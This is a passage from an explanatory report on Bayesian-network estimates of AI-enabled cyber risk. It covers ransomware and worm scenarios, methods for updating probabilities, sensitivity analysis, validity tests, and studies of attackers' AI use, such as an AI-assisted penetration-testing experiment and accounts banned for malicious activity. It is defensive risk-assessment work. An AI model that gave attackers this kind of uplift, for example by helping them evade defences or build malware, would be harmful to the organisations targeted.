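The model has the same problem with dependence. Multiplying the share of attackers who could build a worm by the share who would release one is correct only if the second share is a share of those who could build one. Suppose 10 percent of all attackers are capable and 10 percent are willing. If the two are independent, 1 percent are both. But if the capable attackers are mostly states that fear retaliation, and only 2 percent of them are willing, 0.2 percent are both. AI could change this relationship by making many more people capable, including some with less to lose. Before 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that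 infected thousands or millions of computers.

Halstead and Righetti simplify by treating all attackers in a class, such as the most capable states, as equally capable. Respondents asked directly about the total risk can allow for differences between attackers and for dependence, but a critic can't see how they did so. The experts and superforecasters broadly agreed on the risk's order of magnitude but disagreed strongly about states' willingness and the capability of mid-level attackers. Some of these disagreements may have cancelled out in the total.

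The estimated damage is far larger than in the ransomware scenario, partly because one worm can hit many organisations at once. The survey also asked specifically about very large attacks. In the nine-scenario study, the experts had to include rare disasters in their estimates of average damage, which Murray and colleagues consider hard to do by intuition. They suggest modelling these extreme losses separately in future.

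The worm study's AI scenario may also be closer than its respondents expected. The median expert thought AI would reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They do not think the scenario's condition has been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

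## Updating the network when evidence arrives

Researchers use the word "updating" for four different operations. One is entering a new AI model's benchmark scores in the ransomware network, which an analyst can do in a few minutes. Another is redrawing part of the network, which the analyst has to do if ransomware gangs stop locking files and only steal them. The analyst may then have to consult the experts again.

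| Operation | What the analyst needs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a new score | The score | The state of a root node, and the risk that follows from it |
| Reasoning back from an outcome | An observed outcome, and how common each cause was beforehand | The probabilities of the causes in that case |
| Revising the probabilities | Counts of successes and failures under known conditions | The conditional probability tables |
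| Changing the structure | Signs that attackers or defenders work differently | Nodes, arrows and the tables that go with them |

### Entering a new benchmark score

The experts have already given an estimate for each level of AI, so the analyst only has to change a benchmark node's state and rerun the simulation. If the capability of the attackers' AI is uncertain, Murray and colleagues also allow a probability distribution over the node's states. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the AI is at the October 2025 level on both benchmarks and a 30 percent chance that it solves every task. The ransomware totals for these two cases are $246 million and $555 million a year, so the expected damage is 0.70 × 246 + 0.30 × 555, or about $339 million a year.

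The same distribution can also describe a mixture, in which 30 percent of attackers have the stronger AI. In this simple calculation, the average is about 339 million either way, and with a mixture that is the damage the analyst expects. If all attackers use the same AI and the analyst doesn't know which, the expected damage is 246 million if it is the weaker AI and 555 million if it is the stronger one.

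Entering a new score in the network doesn't test the experts' probability tables. If the experts were wrong about how much an AI at that level helps attackers, the updated estimate will be wrong too.

### Reasoning back from an outcome

Suppose attackers use AI in 30 percent of attacks, and attacks succeed 12 percent of the time with it and 6.4 percent without it. If an attack has succeeded, the probability that it involved AI is

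$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.12}{0.30 \times 0.12 + 0.70 \times 0.064} = 0.446$$

After a failed attack, the probability that the attacker used AI falls slightly, from 30 percent to 28.7 percent. The updated probability depends heavily on how common AI use was before the evidence arrived. If attackers used AI in only 5 percent of attacks, a successful attack would raise the probability to just 9 percent.

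Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning. They suggest setting an outcome node to a state such as "intolerable risk" and looking at which causes become more likely, to find the combinations of events that could lead to it.

In backward reasoning, finding one cause of an event can also make another cause less likely, even if the two are unrelated. Take the earlier noisy-OR example, in which a phishing campaign has a strength of 0.4, a flaw in the web server 0.3, and the background probability is 0.05. Suppose each cause is present in 20 percent of companies, independently of the other. After a break-in, the probability of a phishing campaign rises from 20 to 52 percent. If investigators then discover that the server had the flaw, the probability of a phishing campaign drops to 31 percent, because the flaw may be enough to explain the break-in. Statisticians call this "explaining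 away".

The nine-scenario study's network can't be used to answer most backward questions because some of the probabilities in its tables are missing. Murray and colleagues describe it as "somewhat underparameterized". The experts estimated how often attackers succeed at a step after succeeding at the previous one, but not how often they succeed after failing at the previous one. The forward calculation doesn't need the missing probabilities, because an attack with a failed step has already failed.

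Suppose an attack step succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the next step succeeds 50 percent of the time when the first has succeeded. An investigator learns that the second step failed. If the second step is impossible without the first, the probability that the first succeeded is now 0.30/0.70, or 43 percent. If attackers manage the second step half the time even after failing at the first, it is 0.30/0.50, or 60 percent. The study's tables are compatible with both answers.

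An analyst can use the network to infer an attacker's likely level of AI from the success of a whole attack, since the network has a success probability for every level. But the analyst would also have to supply the share of attackers at each level. The study has no such figures because it assumes that all the attackers in a scenario make full use of the same AI.

Observed outcomes can also change how much weight each expert gets. Suppose two experts start with equal weight, one puts the average success rate of a step at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, and 6 of 10 observed attempts succeed. This result is 16 times as likely if the second expert is right, so that expert's weight should rise from 0.50 to 0.94. The simulation should then pick between them using the new weights instead of equal chances. However, neither expert was close to the observed 60 percent, so a high weight may only mean that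 the other experts did worse.

### Revising the probabilities themselves

An expert thinks that an attack step succeeds about 40 percent of the time and expresses this as Beta(4, 6), a beta distribution with a mean of 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40. The analyst can treat this opinion as if the expert had watched ten attempts and seen four succeed. If real data then show $y$ successes in $n$ attempts, the analyst adds them to the imaginary ones:

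$$\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta) \rightarrow \text{Beta}(\alpha + y,\ \beta + n - y)$$

After 18 successes in 30 attempts, the distribution is Beta(22, 18), with a mean of 0.55. This mean is a weighted average of the expert's 0.40 and the observed 0.60. The data get three times the weight because there are 30 real attempts, while the expert's estimate is treated as 10 imaginary ones. The standard deviation falls from 15 to 8 percentage points.

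The number of imaginary attempts, $\alpha + \beta$, therefore determines how quickly data change the expert's estimate. With 2 imaginary attempts instead of 10, the same data would move the mean to 0.59. With 100, the mean would reach only 0.45. Jackson and colleagues suggest basing this number on the expert's confidence. An expert who is 90 percent confident that the probability lies between 20 and 80 percent gets only six or seven imaginary attempts, while one who is equally confident in a range from 40 to 60 percent gets almost 70. Overconfident experts therefore get too much weight, and correcting their estimates takes more data.

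Abdelmagid, Ezell and McShane (2026) had to choose many such weights in *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification*. Their network estimates whether small American businesses can adopt "zero trust" security, which checks every request for access, even from inside the company. In a 2020 survey, 32 percent of 500 small businesses named limited budgets as a barrier, which the researchers expressed as Beta(161, 341), with a weight of 502. They found no suitable figures for the use of single sign-on, which gives employees one login for many services, so they chose Beta(2, 8), with a weight of 10. Many of the other weights lie between 20 and about 100 and are largely a matter of judgement.

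A survey of 500 companies may need a weight below 500, because the sample size accounts for chance in who answered but not for answers that are out of date or companies that differ from those in the model. If 50 of 100 companies in a new survey named limited budgets, the estimate would rise from 32 to only 35 percent with a weight of 500 for the old survey, but to 44 percent with a weight of 50. Abdelmagid and colleagues had no new data for the network to learn from and entered single probabilities in their software, so the weights had no effect on the network.

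Real attempts also update only the row of the table that matches their conditions. Thirty attacks with current AI provide no direct evidence about AI that nobody has built, so the rows for future AI remain the experts' guesses. An analyst who finds that the experts were far off about current AI should still trust the future-AI rows less.

Tables learned from old cases can be useful in new ones. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* (2024) proposes a library of tables for different categories of incident and suspect. A police team could prepare these tables in advance and insert them into the model of an incident as it unfolds. The team can ignore how the tables in a category are related when making a decision about one incident, but these relations matter a great deal for a policy covering many future incidents, since the same error may affect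 all of them.

### Filling gaps in the records

The beta calculation needs complete records, but investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. For incomplete records, Jackson and colleagues suggest the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which searches for the probabilities that make the available data most likely.

Suppose an analyst has records of 200 attacks. For 100 of them, investigators established whether the attackers used AI. The attackers used it in 40 of these attacks, 8 of which succeeded, and didn't use it in the other 60, 4 of which succeeded. For the remaining 100 attacks, 10 of which succeeded, nobody knows whether the attackers used AI.

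The algorithm starts from rough estimates, such as the 30, 12 and 6.4 percent used above. It then repeats two steps:

1. **Expectation.** It divides each incomplete record between the possibilities. A successful attack counts as 0.446 of an attack with AI and 0.554 of one without. A failed attack counts as 0.287 and 0.713.
2. **Maximisation.** It recalculates the probabilities from these completed counts.

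The new probabilities change how the algorithm divides the records in the next round, and it continues until the numbers settle.

| | Attacks with AI | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 30% | 12.0% | 6.4% |
| After one round | 35% | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Final estimates | 40% | 18.5% | 6.1% |

In this version, the expert's estimates are only a starting point and don't affect the final result. To keep their influence, the analyst adds the expert's imaginary attempts to the counts in every round.

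The algorithm can't make up for data that nobody records. If investigators looked for AI only after successful attacks, the data would contain no information on how many failed attacks involved it, and the answer would depend on the starting estimates. The standard method also gives wrong estimates if whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, for instance because attackers who use AI are better at hiding how they work.

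### Changing the nodes and arrows

The ransomware group Clop used to steal its victims' data and lock their files, but Murray and colleagues note that it increasingly only steals data. They expect analysts to have to revise or retire their models as crime changes. In their ransomware network, locking the files is the last step and has an 80 percent probability of success. An analyst who recorded Clop's new attacks as failures at this step would lower that probability, and ransomware would look less dangerous even though the group had only changed its method.

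Removing the step would raise the baseline probability of a successful attack from 6.4 to 8.0 percent. The damage estimate would also need to change, because recovery makes up 650,000 of its 815,000 dollars and a company whose files still work can probably recover for less. Victims may also be more or less willing to pay when they only fear a leak. The analyst therefore needs new estimates for several nodes, and data on the old kind of attack may not help.

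Jackson and colleagues, citing a 2014 paper by Flage and others, say that analysts should regularly review a network's structure as well as its probabilities. Attacks on shipping, for example, have changed over time. *Decoding dependencies among the risk factors influencing maritime cybersecurity* (Mohsendokht, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a network built from more than 160 attacks on ships, ports and shipping companies between 2001 and 2023. The year was more closely related to the type of attack than any other factor was. In ports, ransomware has replaced denial-of-service attacks as the main threat, and on ships, false position signals have replaced jamming. Some of this relationship may be chance, because 23 years and seven types of attack leave an average of only about one incident for each combination.

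Mohsendokht and colleagues also used the data to choose the arrows. Their program measures how much knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about another and connects the factors with the strongest links. This can reveal connections that experts have missed, but only among factors in the database. They left out victims' ability to prevent attacks because the database had no information on it.

If methods change gradually, the analyst may be able to keep the structure and give old data less weight. Halving both numbers in Beta(22, 18) gives Beta(11, 9), which has the same mean of 0.55 but shifts more with each new attempt. Adding a node takes more work. For example, a yes-or-no parent node for whether the victim uses AI to detect attacks would double the number of rows in each table it affects, and data from before such defences existed could fill only the rows for victims without them.

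### Unreliable reports

In the calculations so far, the analyst knew whether an attack had succeeded. Suppose the analyst instead has only a report that it succeeded, and the report is "80 percent reliable". Two standard rules for updating the probability that the attackers used AI give different answers, because the 80 percent means something different in each.

Under Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the analyst has considered everything and now believes that the attack succeeded with probability 0.80. The rule averages the answers for a successful and a failed attack:

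$$0.80 \times 0.446 + 0.20 \times 0.287 = 0.414$$

Pearl's method of virtual evidence treats the 80 percent as a property of the source, which would produce such a report after 80 percent of successful attacks and 20 percent of failed ones. The analyst adds a node for the report, with an arrow from the attack's outcome. The probability of a report is then 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.20 = 0.272 for an attack with AI and 0.238 for one without, so

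$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.272}{0.30 \times 0.272 + 0.70 \times 0.238} = 0.328$$

The report has much less effect here because only 8 percent of attacks succeed, so most such reports would be false alarms. The report raises the probability of success to 26 percent.

Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's rule can give very different probabilities from the same uncertain evidence. In an example from Jacobs (2018), *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, a disease affects 1 percent of people, and someone reads a test result in the dark and is 80 percent sure it is positive. The probability of disease is 12 percent under Jeffrey's rule and 3 percent under Pearl's. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct a belief after a surprising new situation and Pearl's to add evidence to what one already believes, but admits that this guidance is vague.

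For cyber incidents, the choice between Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method depends on where the number comes from. If an investigator has examined the victim's systems and concludes that a break-in is 80 percent likely, they have probably already considered how rare break-ins are, so Jeffrey's rule fits. Pearl's method suits an automatic alarm with known error rates. Experiments in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) show that misinterpreting uncertain evidence can greatly change the results.

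The order of the reports matters only under Jeffrey's rule. If one investigator puts the probability of success at 80 percent and another later puts it at 60, the analyst ends up at 60, or at 80 if the investigators report in the opposite order. Pearl's method gives the same result either way, but the analyst needs to know whether the reports are independent.

### Data that contain mostly successful attacks

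Suppose attackers try a step 1,000 times and succeed 100 times. If 60 percent of the successes and 5 percent of the failures become public, the analyst sees 60 successes and 45 failures. Updating on these counts changes an expert's Beta(4, 6) prior to Beta(64, 51), which has a mean of 56 percent although the true rate is 10 percent. More data of this kind would make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate.

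The solution is to include publicity in the model. A success is 12 times as likely as a failure to become public, and adjusting for this brings the estimate from the public data back to 10 percent. But the publicity rates are uncertain. If an analyst assumed that 10 percent of failures became public instead of 5 percent, the estimate would be 18 percent.

If AI helps attackers remain unnoticed, more of their successes will be missing from the data, and AI will look less useful to them than it is. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for security products, and they recommend combining several kinds of sources.

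Even large incident databases have this problem. Abdelmagid and colleagues searched a database of 137,439 cyber incidents and found 1,486 that involved small American businesses, which they used to estimate how common different attacks are. Such records can show which attacks make up most of the reported incidents, but not how often attempts succeed, because the number of attempts is unknown.

### Counting the same evidence twice

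Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new AI model is a strong hacker. Strong models pass Cybench 90 percent of the time and weak ones 30 percent, so a pass raises the chance to 56 percent. If the model also passes BountyBench, with the same pass rates, an analyst who treats the two results as independent would raise the chance to 79 percent.

But the two benchmarks test some of the same skills, and a weak model may do well on both for the same reason, such as training on similar puzzles. If 95 percent of the strong models that pass Cybench also pass BountyBench, and 70 percent of the weak ones do, the correct chance that the model is strong is 64 percent. If every model that passes Cybench also passes BountyBench, the second result adds no information and the chance stays at 56 percent.

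The nine-scenario study uses only one benchmark per risk factor, so it avoids this mistake within each factor. The mistake could arise if the team followed its own suggestion to combine several benchmarks into a hidden measure of AI capability. The network would then need an arrow between the benchmarks or another common cause for them. According to *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024), Jeffrey's approach evaluates several pieces of evidence independently, while Pearl's evaluates them as dependent.

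Expert estimates can also lead to double counting. If the expert behind Beta(4, 6) had already read about the 30 attempts, updating the estimate with them would count them twice. A break-in can also be counted twice when two security companies describe it under different names. Analysts can reduce the problem by asking experts which data they relied on and adding only later incidents.

### Models updated on real alerts and incidents

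*Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) reports that researchers have used Bayesian networks in cybersecurity mainly to detect intrusions. Intrusion detection suits updating because monitoring tools supply evidence constantly and investigators can often find out later whether an alarm was right.

Attackers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois logged in with stolen passwords and looked like ordinary users. In *Identifying Compromised Users in Shared Computing Infrastructures*, Pecchia, Aashish and colleagues (2011) used a Bayesian network to combine alerts from several security tools with information about each user. On three years of real incidents, the network identified the stolen accounts effectively and removed about 80 percent of the false alarms. A related model in *Preemptive Intrusion Detection* (2014), tested on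 incidents from 2008 to 2013, found six malicious users whom the analysts had missed.

*On Preempting Advanced Persistent Threats Using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Cao, 2019) presents a model meant to stop attacks before they do damage. The model is a factor graph, which is related to a Bayesian network but connects variables by scoring their combinations instead of using arrows. In the historical data, the most serious alerts always came too late, so the model combines earlier signs that mean little on their own. After learning from 60 past attacks, it identified 91.7 percent of another 60 before any data were lost. In a test with ten new attacks, it stopped all ten before they could steal data, eight of them before they compromised the system. It then ran for a month on a live system with about 94,000 events a day and took about one second per decision. The live trial shows that the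 model was fast enough for that system, but not how many real attacks it would catch.

The shipping network predicts the type of attack from facts such as the target, the region and the year. Mohsendokht and colleagues trained it on 80 percent of the incidents and tested it on the rest. They report an accuracy of over 93 percent, although their results table shows 28 correct answers out of 31, or 90 percent. Since the data contain only recorded attacks, the network can estimate what kind of attack a port has probably suffered, but not how likely the port is to be attacked.

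*A comparative Bayesian network and machine learning framework* (2026) presents a newer shipping model that predicts cyber risk in narrow waterways. The model has not undergone even this test, because its test cases came from a simulation consistent with the network itself. The paper therefore presents the results as a proof of concept, not as evidence that the model can predict real attacks.

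## Testing whether the estimates can be trusted

Finding out whether the estimates are right takes evidence from outside the network, and there is still very little of it. Tests on simulated cases prove little because a network can't be used to confirm its own estimates. Sensitivity analysis can show which estimates affect the result most and so deserve the most checking.

### Changing one estimate at a time

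The simplest method is to change one entry in a table and recalculate. In the three-node example at the start, the probability of large damage is

$$0.40 \times (0.70\,a + 0.30\,b)$$

where $a$ is the chance that an attack succeeds with low-capability AI and $b$ is the chance with high-capability AI. With the original values of 0.10 and 0.20, the result is 0.052. Raising $a$ by ten percentage points increases it to 0.080, but raising $b$ by ten points increases it only to 0.064. The estimate for low-capability AI matters more because more attackers have such AI.

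The table shows the results of this method for the ransomware baseline, which is 104 million dollars a year when every estimate is at its most likely value. In each row, one estimate changes from its 5th to its 95th percentile while the others stay at their most likely values.

| Estimate | Range | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1–40 | $10–417 million |
| Attempts per group | 75–500 | $39–260 million |
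| Execution | 20–90% | $42–188 million |
| Initial access | 25–90% | $43–156 million |
| Privilege escalation | 25–90% | $37–134 million |
| Lateral movement | 50–80% | $80–128 million |
| Collection | 75–95% | $87–110 million |

A better count of ransomware groups would therefore be far more useful than better data on how attackers collect files. But changing one estimate at a time doesn't show how the estimates reinforce each other. For example, raising execution from 50 to 90 percent adds $83 million if there are 10 groups and $333 million if there are 40.

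In the Berkeley paper, Jackson and colleagues recommend varying the root nodes to see which changes would do most to push a risk past an acceptable limit. Developers could then set intermediate limits on single variables to get a warning before the overall risk becomes intolerable.

### Borgonovo's delta

Borgonovo's delta lets all the factors vary at once. It measures how far learning one factor's true value would change the distribution of total risk. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) gives the formula:

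$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\, E_{X_i}\left[\int \left| f_Y(y) - f_{Y \mid X_i}(y) \right| dy\right]$$

Here $f_Y$ is the distribution of total risk when every factor is uncertain, and $f_{Y \mid X_i}$ is the distribution once the analyst knows the value of factor $i$. The integral is the area between the two curves, and $E$ averages that area over the factor's possible values. Two curves that don't overlap have an area of 2 between them, so halving the result keeps delta between 0 and 1.

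Suppose there are either 10 or 40 ransomware groups, and their attacks succeed either 5 or 20 percent of the time, with all four combinations equally likely. If each group makes 200 attempts a year and each success costs 250,000 dollars, the yearly total is 25, 100 or 400 million dollars, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. If the analyst learns that there are 10 groups, the probabilities become 50, 50 and 0 percent. Half the sum of the sizes of these changes is 25 percentage points. Learning that there are 40 groups has an equally large effect, so delta is 0.25 for the number of groups. It is also 0.25 for the success rate.

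The usual alternative to delta measures how much of the variance each factor explains. *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) points out that this approach assumes that variance is enough to describe the spread and that the inputs are independent, while delta needs neither assumption. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) adds that taking the logarithm of the output leaves delta unchanged but can greatly change how the variance-based measures are interpreted. Delta therefore suits cyber losses, where a few enormous totals can account for most of the variance.

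Murray and colleagues calculated delta for the four risk factors in all nine scenarios, at each level of AI. They found that no single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. The finding doesn't establish that conclusion, because one factor could contribute twice as much as another and still not explain most of the uncertainty. But the finding does mean that no single piece of research, such as a better count of attackers, would make the totals precise.

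Delta reflects only the uncertainty that the experts expressed. A factor with too narrow a range gets a low delta, which is a problem in the eight scenarios that rely on a language model's ranges. Influences without a node, such as better defences, get no delta. The simulation draws every factor from one expert at a time, so one factor's value is a clue to which expert was picked, and therefore to the values of the other factors. Part of a factor's delta may therefore come from differences between the experts.

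### Five tests of validity

Jackson and colleagues warn that neither a good fit to data nor experts' general approval would be enough to validate a network for AI risk. They recommend adapting seven tests that Pitchforth and Mengersen proposed in 2013 for Bayesian networks built from expert judgement, and they give examples of five of them.

A network has nomological validity if its structure, meaning its nodes and arrows, matches established accounts of how attacks work. The nine-scenario study mostly passes this test, because the team took its attack steps from ATT&CK and refined the scenarios with four cybersecurity experts. But ATT&CK may not be keeping up with how attackers use AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used it to classify the activity of 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They found that it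 has no entry for AI that links attack steps together and decides for itself what to do next. This ability set the most dangerous attacker they examined, an espionage group, apart from dozens of medium-risk accounts that used about as many techniques. A network with one node per tactic has no obvious place for such an ability, so experts would have to spread its effect over all the nodes.

A model has face validity if specialists agree that it seems to measure what it should. The SaferAI team had an expert review each baseline, and tested one reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is a good sign, but the test involved only one person, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than honest mistakes. The links between benchmarks and attack steps had weaker face validity, as some experts told the team that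 the benchmark task in a question had little to do with the attack step they were estimating.

By Murray and colleagues' own account, the nine-scenario study fails on content validity, meaning that it leaves out important things. They list the lack of a benchmark for deceiving people, the omission of defenders' reactions and the difficulty of modelling completely new kinds of attack. They also had to define the scenarios so narrowly that the results can't be added up to a figure for global cyber risk.

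The estimates also omit the chance that an AI developer's safeguards stop attackers from using its model. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that attackers get unrestricted access. This works only if the analyst multiplies the *increase* in risk, since attackers without access can still attack without it. If half the ransomware groups had access to the best AI of October 2025, the yearly total would be about 175 million dollars, halfway between the 104 million expected if no groups had access and the 246 million expected if all did. Halving the 246 million would give 123 million, which is too low.

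Concurrent validity means agreement with other measures of the same risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a network's results with red-teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The nine-scenario study compares human experts with a language model, which is a weaker test because it only sets one group of judgements against another. The rough match between the ransomware model and recorded ransom payments is better evidence, but it tests only the baseline, not the estimates involving AI.

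The remaining test is of predictive validity, the ability to predict new incidents from earlier data. Some of the intrusion-detection networks have passed such a test, but on the narrower question of which users or events are malicious. The SaferAI team had not compared its nine models with real incidents when it published them. Jackson and colleagues propose using known campaigns as test cases, such as one from 2025 in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. But one campaign can't show whether a probability is right, because even an event with a probability of 5 percent should happen one time in twenty.

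The SaferAI team has suggested testing its models' predictions against consistent yearly statistics. If a model predicts ten times as much damage as the baseline and the statistics show no change, something is probably wrong with the model. A smaller predicted increase would be harder to test. For ransomware with the best AI of October 2025, the simulated totals vary so widely that almost any plausible damage figure would fit them. The predictions also assume that all attackers make full use of AI, so the modellers could blame a failed prediction on slow adoption. To prevent this, they would have to state in advance how many attackers they expect to use AI.

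### What a controlled study found

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran the kind of experiment that could inform a probability table more directly than a benchmark does. They studied penetration testing, in which people with permission attack a network to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair access to an AI coding agent. Each participant then had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network.

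All 40 people broke into the outer part of the network. Of the 20 with AI, 13 (65 percent) also found weaknesses on the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it (15 percent). The ratio of these rates, or uplift, is 4.3. Because the groups were so small, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 13.

An analyst can't enter this uplift directly in the ransomware network. The closest step there is lateral movement, which has a baseline probability of 65 percent, so AI could multiply it by at most 1.5. A high baseline is plausible because ten criminals with months to work should do better without AI than one person with eight hours. The analyst could instead transfer the change in the *odds*, the ratio of successes to failures. AI multiplied the odds by about 10.5 in the experiment, which would raise a 65 percent baseline to 95 percent. But the experiment doesn't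 show that odds transfer between settings any better than probabilities do.

The result casts some doubt on the ransomware panel's view of lateral movement. According to the experts' estimates, this step accounted for little of the increase in attackers' success with the AI of October 2025. However, the participants used a newer AI model, and getting into the internal network took more than this one step.

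Yu and colleagues also let the same AI attack the network without human help. It found 22 weaknesses and scored 76 points, while people with AI averaged 66 and people without it averaged 27, but it never got into the internal network. Its high score therefore did not indicate that it would get stuck there, or that it would help people get further. This is a serious problem for models like the one in the nine-scenario study, which estimate what attackers can do with an AI from what the AI can do alone.

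The banned accounts provide a rougher comparison. Guru and colleagues found that 84 percent of them used AI to evade defences and 67 percent to develop malware, but only 6.5 percent for lateral movement. The nine-scenario study assumes full use of AI, so it may overstate what AI currently adds to the later steps of an attack. It also often treats preparation and evasion as certain to succeed, so in those cases the most common uses of AI can raise the estimated risk only through other nodes.

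These figures measure how often attackers asked for help, not whether the help worked. They also come from one company, which included only the accounts it knew enough about to classify. Attackers who use AI inside a victim's network may be better at avoiding detection or prefer models they can run themselves. The pattern may also be changing. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year, although better detection may explain some of the rise.

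### Precision and benchmarks

A total such as 246 million dollars looks more reliable than the guesses it is based on. Murray and colleagues accept that their estimates are very uncertain, but argue that specific numbers, unlike labels such as "high risk", let experts identify exactly where they disagree.

The SaferAI team also points to the history of nuclear safety. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study drew heavy criticism, and the American nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident began with such events. This is a good argument for building and publishing such models, but a weaker one for trusting their totals, because nuclear engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail, while nobody has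 comparable records of failed cyberattacks.

The objection to benchmarks is harder to answer. A reader of the team's online summary of the study wrote in 2026 that benchmark scores gave little indication of the likely impact of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The modellers agreed that relying on two hacking benchmarks was probably their main limitation. They are working to add other indicators, including tests in simulated networks and records of incidents. Benchmarks cover future AI and are cheap and repeatable, whereas nobody could run a realistic experiment with a leading state's spies. These are good reasons to use benchmarks if the scores are informative, but they aren't evidence that the scores are informative.

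### Asking experts for the total directly

The same reader thought that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if the team described an AI model to them in detail and asked how much damage it would do. When experts estimate the total damage, they can consider effects that the networks leave out. For example, the number of attacks might soar once they became profitable, or companies might spend more on defence as their losses grew.

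The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier. They cited a textbook that refers to three studies, from 1988, 1994 and 1996, in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates. They admitted that combining the parts might cancel out this advantage. They also argued that a total alone doesn't show where the risk comes from, and that an explicit structure makes experts' disagreements clear.

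The reader was not convinced, and argued that experts who agree on all the narrow questions but disagree about the total must disagree about how to combine the answers. The reader's objection was that a structure chosen by the organisers hides this disagreement. The modellers repeated their worry that broad questions lead experts to imagine different attacks.

Narrow questions reduce misunderstandings, but a network can reveal disagreements only about things it has nodes for. Without a node for how far companies will improve their defences, it would hide a disagreement about that.

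The best solution is probably to ask each expert for both the table entries and a direct estimate of the damage, then compare the two. Suppose an expert's table entries imply 555 million dollars of ransomware damage a year, but the expert's direct estimate is 200 million. The expert may have made a mistake in one of the answers, or the network may lack something the expert considers important. Either way, the analyst knows what to ask next. The GovAI survey on worms used both kinds of question. The SaferAI team would like to do the same but has so far lacked the money and expert time, since estimating a single scenario with human experts cost 10,000 dollars and took eight weeks.

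### Rare extreme losses

The experts in the nine-scenario study had to allow for rare disasters when they estimated average damage. A hypothetical example shows how far off their estimates could be.

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost 500,000 dollars each and the other costs a billion. The average loss is about 1.5 million dollars per attack, and two thirds of it comes from the single disaster. If 200 attacks succeed each year, 82 percent of years will pass without a disaster. An expert who relies on a typical year will therefore estimate the average loss at 500,000 dollars, a third of the correct figure, and may be quite confident about it.

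Even many ordinary attacks reveal little about the average if losses have what statisticians call a fat tail. One common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds $x$ is

$$P(\text{loss} > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest possible loss, and a lower $\alpha$ makes extreme losses more common. With $m$ at 100,000 dollars, lowering $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the median loss only from about 159,000 to 188,000 dollars, but it raises the average from 300,000 to 1.1 million. If $\alpha$ is 1 or lower, the average is infinite. The PERT distribution that the nine-scenario study uses for damage has an upper limit, so the simulation cannot produce an average above that limit, even if the true average is higher.

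An analyst could add a yes-or-no node for whether an attack becomes a disaster, with separate damage estimates for each case. This would make the uncertainty about disasters visible but would not remove it. In the example with a billion-dollar disaster, experts would have to estimate the disaster's one-in-a-thousand probability. If they could say only that it was between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the disaster would add between 100,000 and 10 million dollars to the average damage per attack.

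Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may care more about the probability that losses exceed a certain amount than about the average loss. To calculate that probability, the analyst also needs to know whether attacks tend to succeed together. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 12 of the 13 people who used AI to reach the internal network first got in through the same application. If thousands of criminals with the same AI all exploited one flaw in a popular product, a year's attacks could succeed or fail almost as a group. The average loss might be the same as if the attacks were unrelated, but very bad years would be much more common.

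### Whether the models need to be Bayesian networks

A spreadsheet would be enough for the published calculations. Multiplying Monte Carlo samples drawn from the same distributions in the same way would give the same totals as the nine-scenario study's networks.

A fault tree could do much of the same calculation, since it can represent both steps that must all succeed and alternative techniques. A Bayesian network is more useful when nodes have more than two states, when a common cause such as the attacker's skill affects several steps, or when the analyst wants to enter new evidence. The study can make little use of these advantages because its network has no node for skill and its incomplete tables prevent most backward reasoning.

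These models are still correctly called Bayesian networks, because they meet the definition. The diagram also records the modellers' assumptions more clearly than a spreadsheet would, and others can extend it. But the label is no reason to trust the totals more than the same multiplication in a spreadsheet. Models that investigators update with live alerts make much more use of what Bayesian networks can do.

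A credal network represents uncertainty by using ranges of probabilities in its tables, and it calculates the lowest and highest results compatible with them. If two successive steps have probabilities of 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of completing both ranges from 0.20 to 0.48. Experts don't have to say which values within a range are more likely.

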